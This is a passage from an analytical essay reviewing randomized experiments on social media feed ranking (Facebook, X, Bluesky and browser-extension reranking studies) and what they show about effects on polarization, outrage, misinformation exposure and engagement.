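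People who lost the ranked feed also spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. This makes the shares hard to interpret, because a larger share of fewer posts can be the same number of posts. Suppose a user with a ranked feed sees 200 posts a day, 3% of them from untrustworthy sources, and a user with a chronological feed sees 120 posts a day, 5% of them from untrustworthy sources. Both see six posts a day from untrustworthy sources.

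Some of the time went to other apps. Iyer reports that time on TikTok rose by 36% and time on YouTube by 20%, or about 2.2 and 5.6 hours over the study. Both apps recommend videos by predicted engagement, so some participants partly replaced one ranked feed with another.

Still, Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on affective polarization, disagreement over issues, political knowledge, other key attitudes or turnout. David Lazer, who worked on the project, told Fortune (2023) that the algorithms make it easier for people "to do what they're inclined to do".

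The trial was large enough to detect a change in affective polarization of about 0.03 SD, which is less than one point on the feeling thermometer, based on the spread of Americans' answers in 1978. The result is therefore good evidence that removing Meta's ranking does not have a large, rapid effect on polarization, such as narrowing the gap between the parties by five points within weeks.

Uncivil content made up only about 3% of what the control group saw on Facebook, so halving it removed one or two posts in a hundred. The lack of an effect is less surprising given how small that change was.

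### Meta's emergency measures

Meta was changing its ranking while the trial ran. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed around the election, largely to limit false claims of voter fraud. Because of these changes, which Guess and colleagues had not reported, their control group had a different ranking from the one Facebook normally used.

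In a separate set of Meta data on views of news links, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021 than at other times that year. In the trial, untrustworthy content was 40.9% less common in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues concluded that the temporary changes may explain a considerable part of that gap.

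Their estimate would shrink the gap but not close it. The untrustworthy share in the ranked feed was 59.1% of that in the chronological feed. If the emergency changes had lowered the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the trial, the figure without them would have been 59.1 ÷ 0.76, or about 78%, which is still 22% below the chronological feed. The period of lower views covered only the last seven weeks of the thirteen-week trial, so the correction should be smaller.

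This calculation is rough. Bagchi and colleagues note that election falsehoods may have surged after the vote, in which case the changes would have suppressed more than 24%. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently. Guess and colleagues counted posts by users with at least two reports against them, and Bagchi and colleagues used an outside organisation's ratings of news outlets.

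The objection has less force against the finding on polarization. Bagchi and colleagues did not measure attitudes or incivility. If the emergency changes made the ranked feed calmer as well as more accurate, the trial compared chronological order with an unusually mild ranking and may have missed an effect of the normal ranking. But participants answered the attitude surveys about six weeks into the trial on average, close to election day, so many may have answered before most of the changes took effect. Outsiders cannot check this because Meta has not published the dates of most of the changes.

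Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports the replies. Guess and colleagues stood by their conclusions. They said they had compared the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook used at the time, and that readers should not apply the result to other periods. They added that they had warned in the original paper that changes to the ranking might affect the interpretation. Meta said it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not widely discussed them.

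That reply is reasonable, but it concedes that the trial provides little evidence about Facebook's ranking in an ordinary month. Wagner had earlier called the project's studies rigorous but complained that Meta set the agenda. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects more broadly to academics relying on a platform's own data and methods of classifying posts, because other researchers cannot replicate the findings.

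### Switching X's ranking on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did not need X's help for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, because users could already choose between the ranked For You feed and the chronological Following feed. They paid participants a few dollars to use an assigned feed. Through the polling company YouGov, they recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. The trial lasted an average of seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed it. About 85% said they used their assigned feed always or most of the time.

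Before the trial, 76% of participants used the ranked feed and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers assigned feeds at random within each group, which let them run two experiments at once. They measured the effect of switching the ranking on among the 1,206 people who started with the chronological feed, and the effect of switching it off among the 3,759 who started with the ranked feed.

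Switching the ranking on raised engagement with X by 0.14 SD. It also moved an index of opinions on policy and current events by 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of that size would take someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. Switching the ranking off changed the index by 0.017 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero. The group that switched off was about three times as large, so a shortage of participants doesn't explain that result.

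The raw averages at the end of the trial show the same pattern:

| | Stayed chronological | Switched ranking on | Stayed ranked | Switched ranking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican issues as a share of top priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Considered investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Unfavourable to Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

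Participants' opinions about the news had moved, but neither switch changed a combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization (how people feel about the other party). The estimates were −0.004 SD for switching on and 0.002 SD for switching off. Wellbeing did not change significantly either, so the extra engagement with X among people who gained the ranked feed is weak evidence that the feed made their lives better.

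#### What the ranked feed contained

Participants could earn extra money by installing a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in both their chronological and ranked feeds. News organisations supplied 26.7% of posts in the chronological feeds and 11.3% in the ranked ones. Political activists' share rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, and entertainment accounts' share from 42.4% to 51.6%. The share of conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1%, and that of liberal posts from 32.0% to 33.0%. The ranked feeds still contained almost twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, in a sample where Democrats outnumbered Republicans by more than two to one.

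The change in opinion seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. In their feeds, conservative posts rose only from 52.4% to 54.2% of political posts, which does not convincingly explain the change in their views. Replacing news organisations with activists may have mattered more, but the trial cannot separate the two effects.

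Gauthier and colleagues did not measure anger, so their trial doesn't show whether outrage changed anyone's mind. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the political effect was a by-product of ranking for attention. The most engaging political posts on X at the time happened to be conservative, and he thinks the same kind of ranking could favour other views elsewhere.

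#### Newly followed accounts

Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people followed help to explain why switching the ranking on had an effect and switching it off did not. Participants who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative political activists (by 0.18 SD), but not significantly more likely to follow liberal accounts. Those who switched it off did not significantly change the kinds of account they followed.

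Suppose a man switches to the ranked feed, sees a funny post by an activist he has never heard of, and follows her. If he returns to the chronological feed a month later, her posts and reposts will still appear in it. Someone who has used the ranked feed for years may follow dozens of accounts he discovered this way, and he will still follow them after turning the ranking off.

The saved feeds support this account. The researchers compared the chronological feeds of people who had switched the ranking on with those of people who had never left chronological order. After the trial, the first group's feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts and 28% more by conservative activists. The simulation in *The Myth of the Algorithm* similarly predicted that past ranking would alter the chronological feed that researchers use as a baseline.

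These comparisons involve few people, because only 599 participants ran the extension at the end of the trial and about three quarters of all participants had started on the ranked feed. They also don't prove that the new accounts changed anyone's opinions, because the researchers randomised which feed people saw but not which accounts they followed. People whose views had already shifted may have sought out activists who agreed with them.

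#### Users who had chosen their feed

People on the chronological feed had chosen it over X's default, the ranked feed. They were slightly older, more likely to be white, better educated and more interested in hard news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on such traits, and switching the ranking on still had an effect that switching it off did not. They could not adjust for traits they had not measured. For example, people who like to control what they see might be more likely to choose a chronological feed, and might also react differently when someone changes it.

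Many of these people had probably tried the ranked feed before and left it. The trial may therefore show how the ranked feed affects sceptics who return to it, rather than people who are new to X.

### Three purpose-built feeds on Bluesky

Bluesky lets outsiders build feeds for its users. A team led by William Brady, who also led the 2017 study of moral-emotional words on Twitter, used this to control the whole ranking. Over eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, they gave 2,000 active Bluesky users, all American Democrats or Republicans, one of three feeds. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes an engagement-based feed modelled on those of X and Meta, a reverse-chronological feed, and a "diversified extremity" feed that reduced the influence of extreme users.

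The engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed, according to the university. If 10 in every 100 posts in the chronological feed expressed outrage, the engagement feed would have about 14 before the election and 18 after. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the university's business school, gives the rise in political posts after the election as 57.3%, so the figure of nearly 80% may apply only to outrage.

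Outraged and political posts must have gained a greater advantage in the ranking after the election. More anger on Bluesky cannot explain the whole increase, because the chronological feed drew on the same posts in the same weeks. A single estimate of amplification can therefore be badly out of date within a month, even if nobody changes the software.

Participants with the engagement feed came to see the people in their network as more hostile to the other party, which Kellogg Insight describes as an overestimate. This finding fits the earlier laboratory experiments in which an engagement ranking misled people about what was normal. But neither account reports a change in participants' own feelings about the parties.

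The two accounts contradict each other on how the engagement feed affected people's sense of what others tolerate. Kellogg Insight reports that participants thought their network was less accepting of toxic posts than it was. The university's article quotes Brady as saying the opposite, that participants underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts. Kellogg Insight's version is more likely to be right, because the researchers had expected toxic feeds to make toxicity look acceptable, and both articles present the finding as a surprise. Brady suggests that people saw the arguments under toxic posts and took them as a sign of disapproval.

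The engagement feed did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared. Hardly anyone in the trial engaged with toxic posts or with the emotional, moral and partisan posts the team was tracking. When behaviour is this rare, a few of the 2,000 participants can account for most of it, so the trial could have missed a modest change. The result is still evidence against the idea that two months of an angrier feed will make most readers noticeably angrier in public.

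After the election, users of the diversified feed said they enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. The university's descriptions of the feed's design also differ. Kellogg Insight says that the feed only gave less prominence to accounts that engagement rankings usually promote, without moderating content. Northwestern University says that the design also made toxic posts less likely. If so, the fall in toxicity shows that the feed worked as intended, but not that limiting extreme users would have been enough to cause it.

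Because the researchers ran the ranking themselves, nobody could secretly change it during the trial, as Meta could in 2020. But they also had to decide what counts as an engagement ranking. X subtracts points for predicted reports and limits repeated posts by one author, and a ranking without equally strong rules would give different results. The figures of 37% and 80% are therefore not estimates for X or Facebook. Bluesky's users lean left, so the trial provides less evidence about how such a feed would affect Republicans.

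### Why the results differ

The three trials tested different rankings, and they looked for different effects.

| | Facebook, 2020 | X, 2023 | Bluesky, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who designed the ranking | Meta | X | The researchers |
| Political content in ranked feed, against chronological | Less | About 8% more | More, especially after the election |
| Hostile content in ranked feed, against chronological | Nearly twice as much uncivil content | Not measured | More outrage and toxic political content |
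| Usual feed before the trial | Ranked by default | 76% ranked, 24% chronological | Not reported in the university's accounts |
| Main effects on people | None detected on political attitudes | Policy and news opinions moved when ranking was switched on | Others seemed more hostile |

The evidence on what feeds show is fairly consistent. Meta's ranking favoured incivility, the Bluesky ranking favoured outrage, and Twitter's ranking favoured anger in the audit by Milli and colleagues. The trials agree less about political content, which Facebook's ranking reduced and the rankings on X and Bluesky increased. Facebook had already given less weight to predicted sharing of civic posts in spring 2020, which may partly explain the difference. A law or study that treats all ranking algorithms as the same would miss these differences.

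The effects depend on how firmly people hold the attitude being measured. Most American adults have had years to form a view of Democrats and Republicans, so one autumn's feed adds little. Fewer people have a settled opinion of a foreign president or a new criminal investigation. Participants in the Bluesky trial had an even more direct reason to change their answers, because they were judging the mood of their own network and the feed was one of their main sources on it.

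X's ranking affected opinions about Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which Guess and colleagues could not have asked about because the invasion began in 2022. Meta's ranking might have changed opinions about events that were equally new in 2020. But studies of Facebook and X, by different research teams in different years, both found no significant effect on affective polarization. The claim that switching a whole feed for a few weeks changes how people feel about the other party has little support.

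### What switching off can and cannot rule out

If ranking influences people's politics by introducing them to ideas and accounts, that influence may last after the ranking is switched off. Someone who learned to distrust vaccines from recommended posts in 2019 will not start trusting them because the feed is in chronological order this month. A null effect of switching off is often cited as evidence that ranking has no political influence, but it is evidence of that only if the influence would stop when the ranking does.

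The length of a trial matters as well. Americans' average affective polarization grew from about 25 points on the feeling thermometer in 1978 to about 50 in 2020, or 0.6 points a year. If social media had caused a rise at that speed, six weeks of it would have added about 0.07 points, roughly a tenth of the smallest change that the Facebook trial could detect. One would therefore expect a null result after six weeks whether the long-term effect was zero or as large as the whole national trend. Social media cannot have caused all of the rise, since it began decades before Facebook existed.

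But a null result is not evidence of a hidden effect either, because switching X's ranking off would also have done nothing if the ranking had never influenced anybody. Only the effect of switching it on suggests that it did influence people, and that effect came from a self-selected quarter of the participants.

The table of X users' opinions is also weak evidence that longer exposure adds little. After seven weeks, people who had switched on the ranked feed gave much the same answers as those who had used it all along. On Zelensky, for example, 40.9% of the first group and 41.0% of the second were unfavourable. If the ranking kept moving people to the right year after year, the long-term users should have been much further to the right. The two groups differ in education, age and race, so the match could be a coincidence, but it fits an effect that appears quickly and then levels off. People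 who had reached that level might stay there after the ranking was switched off.

As a further test, Gauthier and colleagues suggest comparing the effects of switching off the ranking with those of leaving a platform altogether. People who leave lose the accounts they follow as well as the ranking. When economists paid Americans to give up Facebook for a month in 2018, an index of political polarization fell. However, much of the fall came from a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view, and their warmth towards the parties did not change significantly. In the 2020 election, leaving Facebook lowered participants' support for Trump, but the effect missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. These results are compatible with an influence from followed accounts but are too weak to establish one. Leaving a platform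 also removes advertisements, group chats and the time spent on it.

A better test would give some new users a ranked feed and others a chronological feed from the day they open an account, then follow them for a year or more. The platforms could easily run such a trial, but outsiders would struggle to find enough people who had never used a ranked feed.

### Authors and whole networks

All three trials changed the feeds of some individuals and left everyone else's alone. Comparing individuals measures the full effect of a ranking only if each person's outcome doesn't depend on other people's feeds. That assumption is false on a social network, because each feed is made of what other people write and share.

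An experiment that changes the feeds of only some users can't measure how ranking affects what authors write. Suppose that 6% of posts would be angry if no one had a ranked feed. Once everyone has one, authors learn that anger gets replies, and 10% of posts are angry. The ranking favours those posts, so they make up 15% of what a typical user sees. A researcher who moves a few thousand users to chronological feeds will find 10% angry posts in their feeds and 15% in everyone else's, a difference of 5 percentage points. Ending ranking for everyone would eventually lower the share from 15% to 6%, a difference of 9 points. Adding more participants would not fix the error, because both groups read the same authors.

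Readers influence one another too. A woman in the chronological group may have a brother with a ranked feed who tells her what infuriated him that day. Iyer lists a related limit that Guess and colleagues acknowledged. Participants with chronological feeds often saw posts from friends whose feeds were still ranked, and these friends passed on some of what the ranking had shown them. Such contact makes the two groups more alike and the measured effect smaller.

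When researchers subtract one group's average from the other's, any effect that reaches both groups equally disappears. For example, a Polish party told Facebook's researchers that it had made most of its posts negative. That change would also have given its supporters and opponents a harsher campaign to talk about, and voters would encounter that campaign on television and at work, whatever order their posts came in.

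The true effect may also be smaller than the measured one. A newest-first feed favours people who post constantly. In a small trial they have no reason to change their habits, but if a whole platform became chronological, a pundit who posts twenty times a day might start posting forty times. Feeds could then be angrier than the chronological feeds in any of these trials. Other authors might become calmer once replies no longer brought them an audience. Nobody knows which change would be greater.

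*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that summaries of the evidence rely too heavily on randomised trials, and so tend to conclude that concerns about social media are overstated. It recommends combining trials with observational evidence, as epidemiologists and climate scientists do when they cannot experiment on a whole society. The warning about what trials leave out is sound, but observational studies struggle to isolate the effect of social media, because a country's use of it changes alongside its economy, television and politicians.

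One compromise is to randomise whole groups of connected people. A platform could change the ranking for every user in some cities and keep it the same in others, then compare what people write and what they read. This would measure some of the effects on local authors and friends. It would still miss effects on national politicians and celebrities, who write for all the cities. Comparing forty cities is also much less precise than comparing forty thousand individuals. The experiment would need a platform's cooperation, and probably an agreement not to alter the ranking halfway through.

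## Experiments that change particular kinds of content

Replacing a feed's whole ranking changes many things at once. On Facebook in 2020, people with the chronological feed saw less uncivil content, but also more politics and more posts from untrustworthy sources. If less incivility made them feel warmer towards the other party, one of the other changes may have cancelled that out. Several teams have since kept the platform's ranking and changed only how much of one kind of post people see.

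### Reordering a feed in the browser

Researchers can change the order of posts in a feed without the platform's help by asking participants to install a browser extension, a small program that alters web pages. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) explains the method. When a participant opens X, the company's server sends her browser a batch of posts that it has already ranked. The extension intercepts the batch before the page displays it and sends the text to the researchers' server, where a language model scores each post for whatever they are studying, such as hostility towards the opposing political party. The researchers' server then reorders the posts, and the extension passes the new order to the page. The extension can also put a short survey between two posts to ask people how they feel while they are reading.

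Reranking posts takes time, and a slow page could itself put people off. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues required every ranking to finish within half a second. They also sent the control group's posts through the same server with the same delay.

The extension can easily move a post down, but moving one up is harder because the extension receives only the posts that the platform has already selected. If X's ranking left out a thoughtful post about immigration, the extension cannot promote it. Researchers can get around this by collecting posts from a list of public accounts or from other participants' feeds.

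The method also misses most social media use, which happens in phone apps that a browser extension cannot alter. Stray and colleagues recruited people who did at least 30% of their social media use on a computer, so up to 70% of a participant's use could have been on unaltered feeds. Extension experiments, like the trials that switched whole rankings, also cannot show how authors or networks would adapt.

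### Moving hostile political posts up or down

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that used a browser extension to change the For You feeds of 1,256 American X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. The researchers had also described the experiment in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024). The participants were Democrats or Republicans whose feeds were at least 5% political, and the researchers told them to use X only through its website.

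A language model checked each political post for eight features:

- animosity towards the other party
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people
- a wish to keep one's distance from the other side
- biased judgement of politicised facts

The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four of these features. A post arguing that Democrats should never compromise on healthcare has only one, so it stayed where it was in the feed. A post calling Republicans traitors whom nobody should trust, befriend or allow to take office would probably have four.

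Participants kept their normal feeds for three days. For the next week, the extension moved hostile posts down for some people and inserted extra ones at random places in the feed for others, and each group had its own control group. Hostile posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw at the start. Moving them down cut exposure by 91%, and adding more raised it by 23%. Participants could still find the posts that had been moved down by scrolling far enough, though few did. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University, "We didn't remove anything," although The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes the posts as removed.

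| Change compared with the control group | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after the experiment (0–100) | +2.1 | −2.5 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked in the feed (0–100) | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, asked in the feed (0–100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed (0–100) | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans. Participants knew the extension might change their feeds, but 74% said they had noticed no effect, so probably few of them guessed which answers the researchers expected. The two treatment groups also moved in opposite directions, which a fault in the method would be unlikely to cause.

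The sizes of these effects are much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the 2.1-degree increase runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be trivial or about twice as large. Anger and sadness changed while people were reading but not significantly in the survey afterwards, so those effects probably faded quickly. The change in warmth was still present a day after the experiment, but the researchers reported no later measurement. They also asked only about feelings towards the other party, while affective polarization is usually defined to include feelings towards one's own party as well.

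The measured effects on feelings were not proportional to the changes in hostile content. Moving posts down cut hostile content from roughly 10.6% of the feed to 1%, a drop of almost 10 percentage points. Adding posts raised it by only 2.4 points, to about 13%, but feelings changed by about as much. The added posts took the reader's own political side, which may have given them more influence. The confidence intervals are also wide enough that the similarity could be a coincidence.

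### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray and colleagues tested whether such effects last and whether other changes to the feed also produce them. They held a competition for new rankings, chose three entries and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, their browser extension applied these rankings to Facebook, Reddit and X on participants' computers. Of the 9,386 participants, 2,729 kept the platforms' normal feeds.

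Two of the rankings only reordered posts and comments. One raised those that a classifier rated as constructive, for showing, for example, compassion, curiosity or reasoning. The other did the same and also lowered those rated as toxic, fearmongering or outraged. The remaining three brought in posts from outside the feed. "Add News" inserted articles from 95 reliable news organisations across the political spectrum. "Challenging Stereotypes" replaced some political posts with surprising ones, such as a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration. "Diverse Approval" replaced some political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Democrats and Republicans would value.

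| Ranking | Polarization (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise constructive posts | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Raise constructive, lower toxic posts | −0.042 | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044 | −0.38 | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51 | +0.01 |
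| All five, as published | −0.027 | −0.37 | +0.32 | −0.20 |

The polarization index combined the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people were having friends in each party. Only Add News and the ranking that lowered toxic posts individually reduced the index by a statistically significant amount. The differences between the five rankings were not statistically significant, so the table does not show that these two were better than the rest.

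The ranking that lowered toxic posts also doesn't isolate the effect of outrage. Its formula gave moral outrage a weight of −1/18 and each of six constructive qualities a weight of +1/6. The weight on outrage was small because its scores closely tracked those for scapegoating and alienation, and the three shared one weight. An outraged post would often lose further points for insults or threats, but the effect on polarization could have come mostly from the compassionate posts that moved up.

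#### How much weight the polarization result can bear

A fall of 0.027 SD is very small. The thermometer gap between the parties averaged 40.4 degrees in this sample, and the new rankings narrowed it by about 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this to two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarization, but the 1.5-degree change is not significant on its own at the usual threshold (p < 0.1 instead of p < 0.05). About half of the change in the index came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which counts as depolarization but is not what most people would hope for from a less hostile feed.

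Stray and colleagues decided in advance to pool the five rankings, so they did not choose this analysis because it gave a good result. Pooling tests whether rankings designed by informed researchers reduce polarization on average, but not whether any particular one does. All five estimates pointed in the same direction, but the shared control group makes this agreement less impressive. If that group became slightly more polarized for some other reason, every ranking would appear to have helped.

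The researchers also registered ten primary outcomes. If none of the rankings had an effect and the outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one result reaching p < 0.05 would be 40%. The polarization result, at roughly p = 0.02, would not be significant after a strict correction for ten tests. It is still more credible than a result picked at random from the ten, because four of the five rankings were designed to reduce polarization.

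Many people dropped out. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and completed at least one survey. The survey before the election had 5,700 respondents, and the one in January had 3,739. People with new rankings were no more likely to drop out than the control group, so dropout probably did not create the difference between them. But the results come from people willing to keep a research program on their computers for months. Although the trial lasted six months, some rankings had little time to change attitudes before the first follow-up survey, because three of them started in October and participants answered the survey at the end of that month.

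The rankings had no significant effect on wellbeing, empathy for the other party, support for political violence or knowledge of the news, which even Add News did not improve. The slight fall in reported user experience came mainly from Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Lowering toxic posts made no significant difference to user experience, although the survey asked people whether they had recently seen anything that affected them negatively or that they considered bad for the world. If outrage were the main thing spoiling people's feeds, one would expect some improvement on this measure. The team's account, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, notes that nobody had properly tested the rankings on users first, and that more news about the other party may be depressing.

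#### An oddity in the time figures

Based on the published totals, time spent fell by about 7% on Facebook and 11% on Reddit, and rose by 11% on X. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform can become less polarizing without necessarily losing engagement.

These totals match a separate calculation for the two rankings that only reordered posts, to within 0.001 minutes on every platform. Averaging all five rankings, weighted by number of participants, would give different totals: −0.29 minutes on Facebook, +0.13 on X and −0.11 on Reddit. The statistical model compared people who had joined and started on the same dates, and the two reordering rankings began a month before the others, so the model may have given the other three almost no weight. The increase of 0.32 minutes on X probably describes only the two reordering rankings. Diverse Approval cut time on X by half a minute, so the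 direction of the effect depends on what replaces the original posts.

### Whether hostility earns engagement

In studies of public posts, those with hostile wording were often shared more, but the researchers could not show that hostility was the cause. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of hostility directly by hiding toxic posts and measuring whether people stayed.

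In July 2022, researchers recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter. A browser extension recorded their normal use for two weeks, then spent six weeks hiding toxic posts, comments and replies on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for about half of them. It hid any text that a classifier scored above 0.3, where a score of 0.3 means that about three in ten people would call the text toxic. Toxic here means rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion, which overlaps only partly with outrage. For example, the extension might hide a cheerful post full of swearing, but it would usually leave up a furious, civil complaint about a hospital.

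The extension hid 6.6% of the content the platforms tried to show. Daily time spent fell by 1.3 minutes on Facebook (9%) and by 0.6 minutes on YouTube (7%). On Twitter the fall was too small to distinguish from zero, but people visited the site 1.4 fewer times a day. Users also saw 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter.

Hiding posts leaves people with less to read, so some of this decline could be automatic. To rule that out for the amount of content, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues counted everything Facebook had offered, including what the extension had hidden. The total still fell by 23%, because people stopped scrolling sooner.

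Alternatively, any departure from the platform's own ranking may reduce use, because the company has already tuned that ranking to hold people's attention. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge gives this some support. Add News left every hostile post in the feed, yet it cut time on Facebook by about as much as the ranking that lowered toxic posts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues respond by citing a Facebook trial that reduced posts from like-minded sources without affecting time spent, and a separate experiment of their own.

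In that experiment, 4,120 people saw a few posts and could open the comments for no extra pay. People who saw more toxic posts were 6 percentage points more likely to open the comments, a relative increase of 18%. No platform had optimised the posts for them, so the result is good evidence that toxicity itself attracts clicks.

The evidence from X is mixed. Hiding toxic posts in 2022 had no clear effect on time spent on the platform, but in 2024 the ranking that lowered toxic posts and raised constructive ones increased it. In the 2024 version of their paper, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time, reposts or likes, and hostile political posts drew no more engagement than milder political ones. The Decoder reports that in the version published in Science, people shown fewer hostile posts spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. If the effect depends on the details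 of the analysis, it is presumably small. Hostility seems to hold attention on Facebook, and perhaps to a lesser degree on X.

The browser extension used in the toxic-content experiment causes a delay that may have affected the results. *Perception of browser extension* (AEA RCT Registry, January 2026) announced a test of whether this delay changes people's experience of Facebook. Pilot results suggested that it does not, but the researchers plan to adjust their findings if it does.

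#### Clicks that people would rather avoid

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues also asked people how much they would need to be paid to read similar posts in a later task. People seemed to want more money to read a hateful post than a comparable neutral one, although the evidence was only suggestive. Profanity made no difference to the amount, and people found a profane post more entertaining than a clean version. Users may therefore click on both hateful and profane posts out of curiosity while wanting to avoid only the hateful ones. Kleinberg's two-selves model predicts this pattern, but the result for hateful posts is too weak to confirm it. The abstract of the paper's May 2026 revision reports that toxicity arouses curiosity but no longer mentions welfare.

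People spent most of the time they saved on other websites. They spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 sites where the extension hid nothing, mainly other social media such as Reddit. If only one company hid hostile content, it might lose users' attention to its rivals, and its users would still see much of the same hostility elsewhere. It therefore has less reason to act than if all platforms acted together.

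#### What participants wrote

Participants' own posts and comments became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. The extension never hid what participants wrote themselves, so their behaviour did change. The simplest explanation is that they saw fewer insults and so wrote fewer rude replies. They may also have come to see milder language as normal, as the laboratory experiments on outrage would predict. In the Bluesky trial, by contrast, what people posted did not change significantly.

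Over the six weeks, however, the posts that the platforms' rankings offered had almost the same average toxicity for people whose toxic posts were hidden (0.064) as for the control group (0.063). If each person's angry replies quickly brought them more posts to be angry about, hiding those posts should have weakened the loop and lowered the first figure. This is only weak evidence against a fast, personal feedback loop, because participants still saw toxic posts on their phones, where they did about 40% of their Twitter reading, and any replies they wrote there would have kept the loop going.

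### Why Meta's trials found no change in attitudes

Meta and outside researchers ran two other trials during the 2020 election besides the one with chronological feeds. Guess and colleagues removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds. Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, reduced the number of posts from sources that shared the reader's politics. According to Stray and colleagues, neither change affected polarisation or other political attitudes.

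One likely reason is that neither change separated hostile posts from harmless ones. A reshared post may be an attack on immigrants or a notice about a lost dog, and a like-minded source may be a cousin who posts wedding photographs. Removing hostile and harmless posts together may leave the share of hostile posts much as it was. Other posts also replace the ones removed. If a Democrat sees fewer posts by Democrats, she may see more by Republicans who insult her. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* gives this as the most probable explanation, since Meta showed people more content from the other side without selecting posts that both sides would appreciate.

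The feeds also differed in how much hostility there was to remove. Uncivil content made up about 3% of an ordinary Facebook feed in 2020. Hostile posts, defined differently, made up more than 10% of feeds in the experiment on X, which excluded people whose feeds contained little politics. Removing nearly all of those posts was a much larger change than any general adjustment to Facebook's feed could have made.

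Timing may also explain part of the difference. Piccardi and colleagues asked people how they felt while they were reading and again the day after a week of changed feeds ended, so their study could detect effects that might not last. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge found smaller effects, and it is the better guide to lasting ones.

The contrast between the two groups of experiments is also weaker than it looks. Meta's chronological-feed trial could reliably detect changes of about 0.03 SD or more, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge found a change of 0.027 SD on a somewhat different index. Meta's trial could easily have missed an effect of that size on Facebook in 2020, so these results don't establish that targeted changes work and broad ones do nothing. Only the week-long experiment on X found effects clearly large enough for Meta's trials to have detected.

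### What reordering shows about the default feed

Piccardi and colleagues showed that the order of posts can change how people feel about their opponents, at least for a short time. They did not show that X's ranking made people more hostile than they would otherwise be, because they compared X's normal feed with versions containing more or less hostility, not with the feed people would have if X did not rank by engagement.

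Estimating the effect of the ranking itself requires knowing how much hostility it adds. Milli's audit found more out-group animosity in Twitter's ranked feed than in the chronological one, so the ranking probably adds some hostility, but nobody has measured how much by the definition used in this experiment. Hostile posts made up 10.6% of the ranked feed. If they made up 9% of a chronological feed, a figure invented for illustration, the ranking would add 1.6 percentage points. Moving hostile posts down cut their share by nearly 10 points and raised warmth by 2.1 degrees, so if the effect is proportional, the extra 1.6 points would lower warmth by about 0.35 degrees. But adding hostile posts lowered warmth by about one degree per percentage point, which implies a drop of 1.6 degrees, more than four times as large.

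Comparing an effect with years of rising polarization can mislead in a similar way, because an effect as large as three years of the national trend does not mean that feeds caused three years of it. After months of altered feeds, participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge still rated their own party about 39 degrees warmer than the other. Most of that gap may have nothing to do with feeds, or it may come from years of reading them, which a few months of milder posts on a computer cannot undo. Neither experiment shows which explanation is right.

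## Ranking by what users endorse

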